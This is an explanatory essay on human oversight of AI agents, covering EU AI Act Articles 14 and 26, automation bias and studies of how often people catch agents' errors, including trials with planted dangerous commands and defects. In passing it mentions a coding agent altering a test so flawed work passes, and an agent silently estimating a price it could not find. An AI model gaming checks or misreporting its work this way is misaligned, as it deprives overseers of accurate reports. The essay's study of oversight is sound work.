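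Article 14 calls for overseers to be able to halt the system "in a safe state", which is harder to achieve with an agent than it may appear. If a shop owner presses Escape while his agent is moving customer records to a new database, the agent stops, but half the records may be in the old database and half in the new one. To halt safely, the agent would have to finish or undo the step, or at least report exactly where it stopped.

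Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a "possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which is known as automation bias. The provider doesn't have to show that overseers resist this tendency. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of actions that a person must review, no maximum approval rate and no required catch rate. A high-risk system's approval rate would therefore not by itself show whether the system complied, even if it were above 90%, like the rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code.

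Point (b) applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. This description fits the cockpit aids and medical software of the early research better than it fits agents. Agents are still covered, but someone who knows she tends to accept recommendations may not realise that she also tends not to check when the system makes none.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

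The requirement that at least two people separately confirm a match is the closest Article 14 comes to setting a fixed amount of supervision. If two people each wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But both start from the same suggested match, so automation bias could push them towards the same mistake. Checking separately helps only if the second person doesn't see that the first has agreed.

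### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in professional work. Article 14 applies to providers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

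The deployer must also monitor how the system works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

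Article 26 does not mention automation bias. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A provider can therefore recommend that nobody review applications for more than an hour at a time, but the article itself sets no such limit.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. Or it may be used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

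Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. How much the system can do without a person and how strongly its design encourages over-reliance matter less. The shop owner's coding agent can delete his customer database, but Article 14 does not apply to it because fixing software for an online shop is not on the list of high-risk uses.

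The same agent could become high-risk if its owner advertised a job and told it to read the applications and pick the best five. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take over the provider's duties. The owner might then be responsible for designing the oversight process. The agent's original developer would normally have to help the owner comply, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

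Annex III also has an exception for systems that the provider decides pose no significant risk, for example because they only check an assessment that a person has already completed. These systems don't count as high-risk, so the duty to address automation bias doesn't apply to them, and no authority reviews the provider's decision beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only supposed to support them, and suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exception.

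### A recruitment agent

The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening system. It extracts information from CVs, converts it into a form that software can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. The system is high-risk even though recruiters make the final decision.

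Suppose a software company sells an agent that does all this and also emails the rejections and books the interviews. A furniture retailer uses it to fill 20 sales jobs and receives 400 applications. The agent shortlists 60 people and rejects 340. The software company could not rely on the exception for low-risk systems, because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring applicants by their personal history is very likely profiling.

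The software company is the provider, even if it uses a language model from another developer, and the retailer is the deployer. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider remains responsible for compliance, although it may lack technical information about the model. The table shows how the two might divide the work, though none of these specific measures is in the Act.

| What overseers must be able to do | What the software company could supply | What the retailer would still have to do |
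|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | Test results showing which CV layouts it misreads | Have the recruiter compare some CVs with their scores |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and a screen that shows the CV before the score | Leave her enough time to read the CV |
| Interpret the output | An explanation of what a score of 72 means | Tell her which requirements the job really has |
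| Override the agent | A queue that holds rejections until she releases them | Let her overrule it without asking a manager |
| Stop the agent | A button that halts the emails and lists those already sent | Decide who contacts applicants rejected by mistake |

Suppose the retailer gives one recruiter two hours to check all 400 applications, which leaves 18 seconds for each, including the time to open it. Even if the software company had supplied everything in the middle column, the oversight would be poor. The retailer might be breaching Article 26, because the "necessary support" for an overseer arguably includes time. But it could reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff.

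The retailer would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system. If the agent turned out to reject people because of their ethnicity, this could count as a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The retailer would then have to inform the software company and the authorities immediately.

### When the duties apply, and what changed in 2026

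Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

The regulation did not change the wording of either article, but it allows Article 14 to be limited for some AI in products where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Machinery moves to a separate system, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

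If the software company starts selling its agent before 2 December 2027, Article 14 will apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Selling the same version to new customers after that date won't trigger the duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies update agents often, so many agents will probably lose this exemption quickly, but it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would always count as a significant change.

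The regulation also weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For a software company whose developers use coding agents, this duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring training on automation bias, and a short course might satisfy it.

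The amended Act mentions agents only in a new annex, which classifies technologies for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The annex lists "agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology. This entry creates no oversight duty.

The duties were delayed mainly because the supporting standards and guidance were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act, including its requirements on human oversight. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. No such standard was available when Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025. In July 2026, the European Union still cited the late standards and guidance as grounds for postponing the duties.

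The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law, but the amended provision gives no date for the oversight guidelines. Companies could therefore have little time to redesign their products after learning what the Commission expects.

### Why awareness may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that enabling people to be aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A provider might treat point (b) as a duty to notify and just add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Skitka's experiments suggest this would achieve little, since even training people about both kinds of error reduced only commission errors.

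Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, so a measure meant to create awareness should have to work. In their view, if awareness is not enough, providers would have to adopt proportionate remedies supported by current research. This is a reasonable way to connect the awareness requirement to paragraph 1, but a provider could reply that legislators would have written a duty to reduce automation bias if they had wanted one.

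Automation bias is the only bias Article 14 names, and the legislative history does not explain why, though people may also reject good advice or look for evidence that confirms what they already think. An opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and called for safety by design, meaningful oversight and training to overcome automation bias. The final Act's introductory recitals leave this reasoning out.

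Another criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the two. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not how tired the overseer is, how many cases she has to review, what her manager rewards or whether anyone will hold her accountable. Research has linked all of these to automation bias, and the furniture retailer controls most of them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14, an interpretation they call plausible but not certain. On this reading, competence, training and support would include whatever the deployer can do to make overseers aware of the bias.

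The bias would also be hard to prove. If the recruiter approves the agent's rejection of a well-qualified applicant, she may have deferred to the agent, or she may have read the CV and agreed. One decision isn't enough to tell which, because a bias is a tendency across many decisions. An experiment could detect it, but recreating the workplace after a complaint would be slow and expensive.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that an expert's review of the working conditions would be more practical. An expert could look at what the overseer learned about automation bias and when she made each decision. A log showing 400 approvals 18 seconds apart would be strong evidence of inattention, although it would not prove that any particular rejection was wrong. Results from planted-error tests, if the retailer ran them, could also be evidence of attention or inattention.

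An overseer's decision often can't be checked against an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't apply the provider's 80% rule and relies more on context. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether she was biased towards the system's output or disagreed with the target.

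### The case for a flexible duty

The vague wording has advantages. High-risk systems include face recognition at a border and software that marks exams, and a measure that works for one may be useless for the other. In some settings, automation bias may be a minor problem compared with other biases. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that prescribing the same measures for every use would miss important differences in context.

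The science is also unsettled, and a flexible duty lets companies adopt better methods without waiting for a new law. A more specific law might well have required a reminder to verify each recommendation, since a reminder is easy to add and sounds sensible. Companies would then have had to display it for years, even though Skitka had already found that such a reminder made no measurable difference. Cognitive forcing has better results, but it also has drawbacks.

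Requiring a minimum override rate could also do harm. If the recruiter had to overrule the agent in at least 5% of cases, she could meet the target by rejecting good recommendations at random. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that even the present duty could encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. That would harm the deployer and any applicants whom the agent had correctly selected but the recruiter rejected.

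These are good reasons not to write a particular method or rate into the law, but weaker reasons for letting companies decide whether their own methods work. As a compromise, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Standards are easier to revise than the Act, though industry may have too much influence over them.

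The most convincing evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement with real people. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The cost is a serious objection for a retailer with one recruiter, but a much weaker one for a software company that sells the same agent to thousands of employers. The company could test once whether recruiters using its standard screen under a realistic workload notice wrong rejections, and tell customers how many cases a person can review before performance falls. It could still choose its own method, and regulators would have results to check.

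### What effective oversight would take

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a more precise account of "effective". They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does a right to object when nobody acts on objections.
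- Epistemic access means that she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control means that she can decide what to do and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible for the outcome. If so, it would be unfair to blame the recruiter for a wrong rejection that she had 18 seconds to notice. The same reasoning gives a principled answer to developers in Wu's survey who worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand.

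Article 14 supports some of these conditions better than others. Being able to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and being able to understand it and interpret its output gives them epistemic access. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is the closest match for self-control, but knowing that attention drifts doesn't prevent it. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, and the remedy there is to change the job.

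Article 14 does not directly address intentions. If the retailer pays its recruiter for each application she completes, she has a reason to approve quickly even though she has the power and knowledge to object. Article 26 might cover this as a failure of support, but only if read generously.

The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for deciding whether it was adequate, because they don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough. Sterz and colleagues also present their account as one of several possible accounts. An account that put accuracy or human autonomy first might lead to different conditions.

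The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. This is a more demanding test than whether the overseer was able to intervene. A recruiter who reads every CV carefully but never changes a wrong decision does not provide effective oversight by this definition.

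The EDPS describes several assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. One is that a person with formal authority to make the final decision will use it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers were free to decide for themselves, but they often followed the rating. Another assumption is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. The system will carry on if it has no way of recognising such a case, or no instruction to stop when it does.

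The EDPS therefore recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The deployer would design the oversight as if the system were acting on its own. The furniture retailer would plan for a recruiter who approves everything, perhaps by holding all rejections for a day or having someone else reread a sample. The document isn't a legal interpretation, so companies can't rely on it to show compliance with Article 14. But its advice would suit agents well, because it doesn't depend on the approver being attentive.

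### Why compliance may not satisfy data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older than the AI Act and already limits what the retailer can do. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. It covers any system that makes such decisions with personal data, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

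A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person approves each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculated credit scores, which lenders used when deciding whether to grant loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court considered whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated score, even though the lender had the formal power to decide. If it was, producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

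They conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not rule out a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. The software company could supply good tools and the retailer could appoint a trained recruiter, yet she might still follow the agent's scores so closely that they decided the outcome. Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do, while the court in SCHUFA looked at what determined the result. For the retailer, a very high approval rate could therefore be more of a problem under the GDPR than under the AI Act, although an accurate agent and a careful recruiter could also produce a high rate.

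### What this means for the four views of oversight

Article 14 permits a rule that people approve each risky action, but it clearly requires approval only for biometric matches, which two people must check. It may also require approval indirectly, because overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The recruiter can override a rejection that the agent has drafted, but once the agent has sent it, she can only apologise and invite the applicant after all. For actions that can't be remedied afterwards, prior approval may be the only way to give overseers that ability. This would resemble the rule that Shavit and colleagues proposed for high-stakes actions.

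Article 14 refers to monitoring the system and stopping it, so its wording most easily fits oversight in which a person watches the agent and steps in. Anthropic's standard of "being in a position to intervene when it matters" is close to the list in paragraph 4. But paragraph 1 still requires the oversight to be effective, and a stop button is little use to someone who doesn't notice the problem. An agent that sends 340 rejection emails in a minute also leaves too little time to react, so the provider would have to slow it down or hold the emails for review.

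An automated reviewer cannot provide all the oversight, because the article requires natural persons to oversee the system. It could be one of the measures a provider builds in, for instance by holding unusual rejections for the recruiter. The article does not specify how few cases can reach a person before the oversight stops being human. Supporters of automated review could argue that a model which catches more mistakes than a tired recruiter better serves the aim of reducing risk. That is a good argument for using the model, but someone would still need to be able to notice when it was failing and change what it did.

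Article 14 is closest to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to redesign agents around the overseer, because it makes the provider responsible for an interface that people can understand and act on. But it does not require the remedies they recommend. A provider could use cognitive forcing, clearer summaries or neither, as long as the oversight was effective. Breaks, rotation and practice without AI are largely up to the deployer, because the Act preserves its freedom to organise its staff. It is unclear whether "necessary support" includes a limit on workload. Such a limit may matter more than the interface for a recruiter who has 18 seconds per application.

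## Do people notice when an agent is wrong?

The four views of oversight rest on different assumptions about how often people recognise an agent's mistakes. Those who favour requiring approval assume that people can spot a dangerous action when a prompt shows it to them. Those who favour letting the agent run assume that people will spot trouble without a prompt. Supporters of automated review think people miss most of what matters, while Mitchell and colleagues think people would notice more if agents were easier to check. The survey of 203 developers showed that many approve actions without close review, but it did not show what they miss as a result.

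### A dangerous command among the prompts

The largest direct test is the trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

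The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who approve without reading get through prompts faster, and so were more likely to reach 50. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore probably not be enough, which is consistent with Yan's experiment.

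### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester refused six commands that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
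| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, a catch rate of 89.6%. The rate is 89.0% for auto mode alone and 13.6% for the tester alone.

The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so they were more likely to miss the commands that auto mode had missed too. This made their review less useful as a second check, which helps most when it catches what the first one misses.

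Some dangers are hard for anyone to see in a command. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but it downloads a program that steals the user's data. A person would have to investigate the program to find out, and few would do that for a setup step.

The overlap is a strong reason not to have an average user approve commands that auto mode has already checked. It is a weaker reason not to ask users about limits they haven't stated, since the automated reviewers in Yang's tests often failed to infer these. Anthropic's testers were working on someone else's project, so they had little private knowledge to contribute.

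### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers weren't working in their own code. Someone who knows that a test environment contains nothing valuable may approve a deletion she would refuse on her own computer. The catch rate could therefore be higher among users protecting their own work, though the trial gives no way to estimate by how much.

Each tester also saw only one planted command. That is enough to estimate an average, but it can't show whether about a seventh of the testers were careful throughout or all of them were careful about a seventh of the time. In the first case, an employer could find the careful people and give them the risky approvals, but in the second, no choice of reviewer would solve the problem.

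Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their overall catch rate of 13.6% would show that some of them were noticing the danger, but their 5% catch rate late in the session would be barely higher than their refusal rate for safe commands.

The company was also testing its own product, and its article does not list the dangerous commands it used. Auto mode may have done well partly because those commands resembled ones its developers had trained or tuned it to block. Even so, the testers would look like a good safeguard only if an independent trial produced a very different result.

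### Mistakes in code that looks finished

The shop owner's altered test was a different kind of mistake because it didn't appear in any prompt he saw. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in work that looks complete.

They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to write six short functions with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Each participant was assigned two tasks of each kind:

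- With no defect, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- With a silent defect, the code was wrong but still passed.
- With a visible failure, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem.

In one silent defect, the program was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

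Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking users whether they are sure would not reliably identify defective code.

Tasks in which participants fixed a defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Part of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking would have found more defects. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

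In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but many of these efforts were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

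This suggests that showing people what to check would achieve more than telling them to check more carefully. The sample invoice would show the shop owner what to check.

Programming skill helped people resolve the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Differences between the defects mattered at least as much as differences between people, since the share resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A different set of defects could easily have produced an average well above or below 39%.

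### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake's team suggests that a failure makes people more careful, but the effect fades quickly.

The 9% is probably too low to be explained by people becoming alert and then relaxing, because they should then have returned to their usual catch rate. They caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. Something else must have lowered the rate to 9%, and it could largely be chance, since the figure comes from only 11 tasks by six people. The difference did remain after an adjustment for task difficulty, and the researchers call it suggestive.

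Feedback on their own misses may have helped participants more. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks in the second half were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Ordinary users seldom learn about the defects they missed.

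### When judging the output is the whole task

Answering a permission prompt interrupts other work. People might do better when their only job is to decide whether an output is right.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge LLM-generated assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating what should be true when the program reaches it, for instance that an invoice's due date is later than its issue date. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with similar confidence in both. If each judgement was a simple yes or no, they caught about half the bad assertions and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

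*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct. They used a standard display of the agent's steps half the time, and a new display the other half. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

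People found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 77% instead of 73%, but the published averages imply that this was only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, according to the same averages. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that a clearer summary can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. The new display put green check marks next to requirements the agent reported as complete, including some that weren't, and these may have reassured people.

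An earlier experiment with 12 people, most of whom had also taken part in the team's first study, helps explain the misses. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". A reasonable process is some evidence that the answer is correct, but an agent can follow one and still read the wrong price from a page.

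The team's first study comes closest of these to having people watch an agent and step in. Participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the browser live and take it over. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three ended up with the right answer. The sample is tiny, but it shows that being able to take over the browser doesn't guarantee a correct result.

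### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

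Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than these average differences.

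The averages also include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all the cases were equally difficult, physicians given wrong advice on the other cases got only about 62% of them right.

But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Some physicians given flawed recommendations might have made the wrong diagnosis on their own, in which case they missed the benefit of good advice but were not misled. The trial therefore shows that many trained physicians failed to correct bad advice, but it does not show how many abandoned a diagnosis they would otherwise have reached.

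In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone before seeing the model's answer and its sources, so their answers can be compared before and after. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%).

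Physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited passage supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign the quality of the citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Still, people can apparently take a source that is merely on the right topic as proof that an answer is correct, much as users of the browser agent did with a reasonable process.

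A second opinion from other models may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 72 physicians received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The automated check informed the physician's decision instead of replacing it, which supports Mitchell's case for redesign. However, these physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

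### Security analysts with an agent that was sometimes wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing, attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In the study, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, another worked without the agent, and a third worked through the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

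The agent was right about every email in the sample, so Bono changed some of its verdicts. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email marked safe and one safe email marked malicious.

| | With the agent's verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a threat that the agent had called safe | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged a safe email that the agent had called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged a safe email that the agent had called safe | 14% | 35% |

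The analysts relied too much on the agent when it raised no alarm, but Bono found no significant effect when it raised a false one. Analysts with the agent also spent more time on malicious emails. Like Skitka's students in the flight simulator, they focused on what the agent flagged and were less careful with the rest.

The same trust also prevented many mistakes. On the 19 safe emails that the agent had correctly labelled, analysts with the agent each raised about four fewer false alarms than analysts without it. They avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra threat they missed, so their trust reduced total harm only if a missed threat does less than about 14 times the harm of a false alarm.

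Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls safe, because analysts tend to agree with it anyway. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the threats it had missed. Whether reviewing those emails is worth the analysts' time depends on how many safe ones they would have to read for each threat they found. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode had allowed, so human review after an automated check may be much more useful in some settings than in others.

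### What the results mean for the four views

| | Who judged | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | 14% | – |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python users, mostly intermediate | 39% (found and fixed) | – |
| Kaufman and Murali | Python programmers | 49% | 26% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Technology company staff | 54% | 0–8% |
| Bono | Security analysts, on emails the agent called safe | 54% | 14% |

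People caught far fewer errors at permission prompts than in the other four studies. One likely reason is that Anthropic's testers were trying to do another task, while evaluating the output was all or much of the job for participants in the other studies. The people, the errors and the stakes also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, it supports setting aside separate time to review plans and finished work, or having a separate person review them, rather than relying on frequent prompts.

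Even people who were concentrating on the output missed about half of the errors. That is poor protection against an action as serious as deleting a database and its backups, and a fixed block or a tested backup would be better. Human approval could still be useful as one of several safeguards.

The results are also a problem for people who rely on watching and stepping in, because that approach leaves users to decide when to look more closely. In three of these studies, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, or became more confident in their misses when the display improved. None of the studies compared watching an agent continuously with approving its actions, so they provide no evidence that stepping in works better.

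### Evidence from real work

None of these experiments measured experts reviewing an agent's high-stakes work in their own organisation. The physicians diagnosed written cases, and the analysts judged real emails outside their normal jobs, for at most $85. One participant in Dissanayake's study said the tasks felt low stakes and so didn't need as much effort. Experts protecting their own systems know them better and have more to lose, which should help them notice mistakes. But real mistakes are rarer than planted ones and come up in the middle of a busy day, so they should be easier to miss. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

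Studies of real work are limited because they seldom identify which outputs were wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes did not rise over the same months.

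Without a count of the defects that reviewers let through, habituation and justified trust are hard to tell apart as explanations for this pattern, as Yu's team largely concedes. The team still thinks habituation fits better, because reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. That argument isn't convincing, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would sensibly inspect its work less, and better code also needs fewer comments.

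*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in working clinics, provides some evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. When the researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, they did little better than guessing. But the comparison didn't count the chatbot's errors, so it doesn't show whether physicians noticed them.

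### A trial that would answer the question

Bono's trial is the best model so far because it used working professionals, real material, random assignment, a group without the agent, and planted errors in both directions. A better test would run this design in people's normal jobs for several weeks. Software engineers, for example, could supervise agents on their own systems, with their usual deadlines and colleagues.

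The researchers would randomly assign the engineers to approve each risky action, to watch the agent and step in, or to use an automated reviewer that refers a few cases to them. A fourth group could use the reviewer and tools that make checking easier. All of them would face the same kinds of planted error, including dangerous commands, subtle defects in finished code and actions that only the engineer has the knowledge to recognize as wrong. The trial should record the share of errors caught, the false alarms, the time people spend and the severity of the errors that are missed.

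Researchers can plant errors safely. Anthropic did so by changing only the text of a prompt, and researchers could also put defects into a copy of the code and remove them before release. Participants would have to agree in advance, which might make them more watchful at first, but a study lasting several weeks would give that effect time to wear off.

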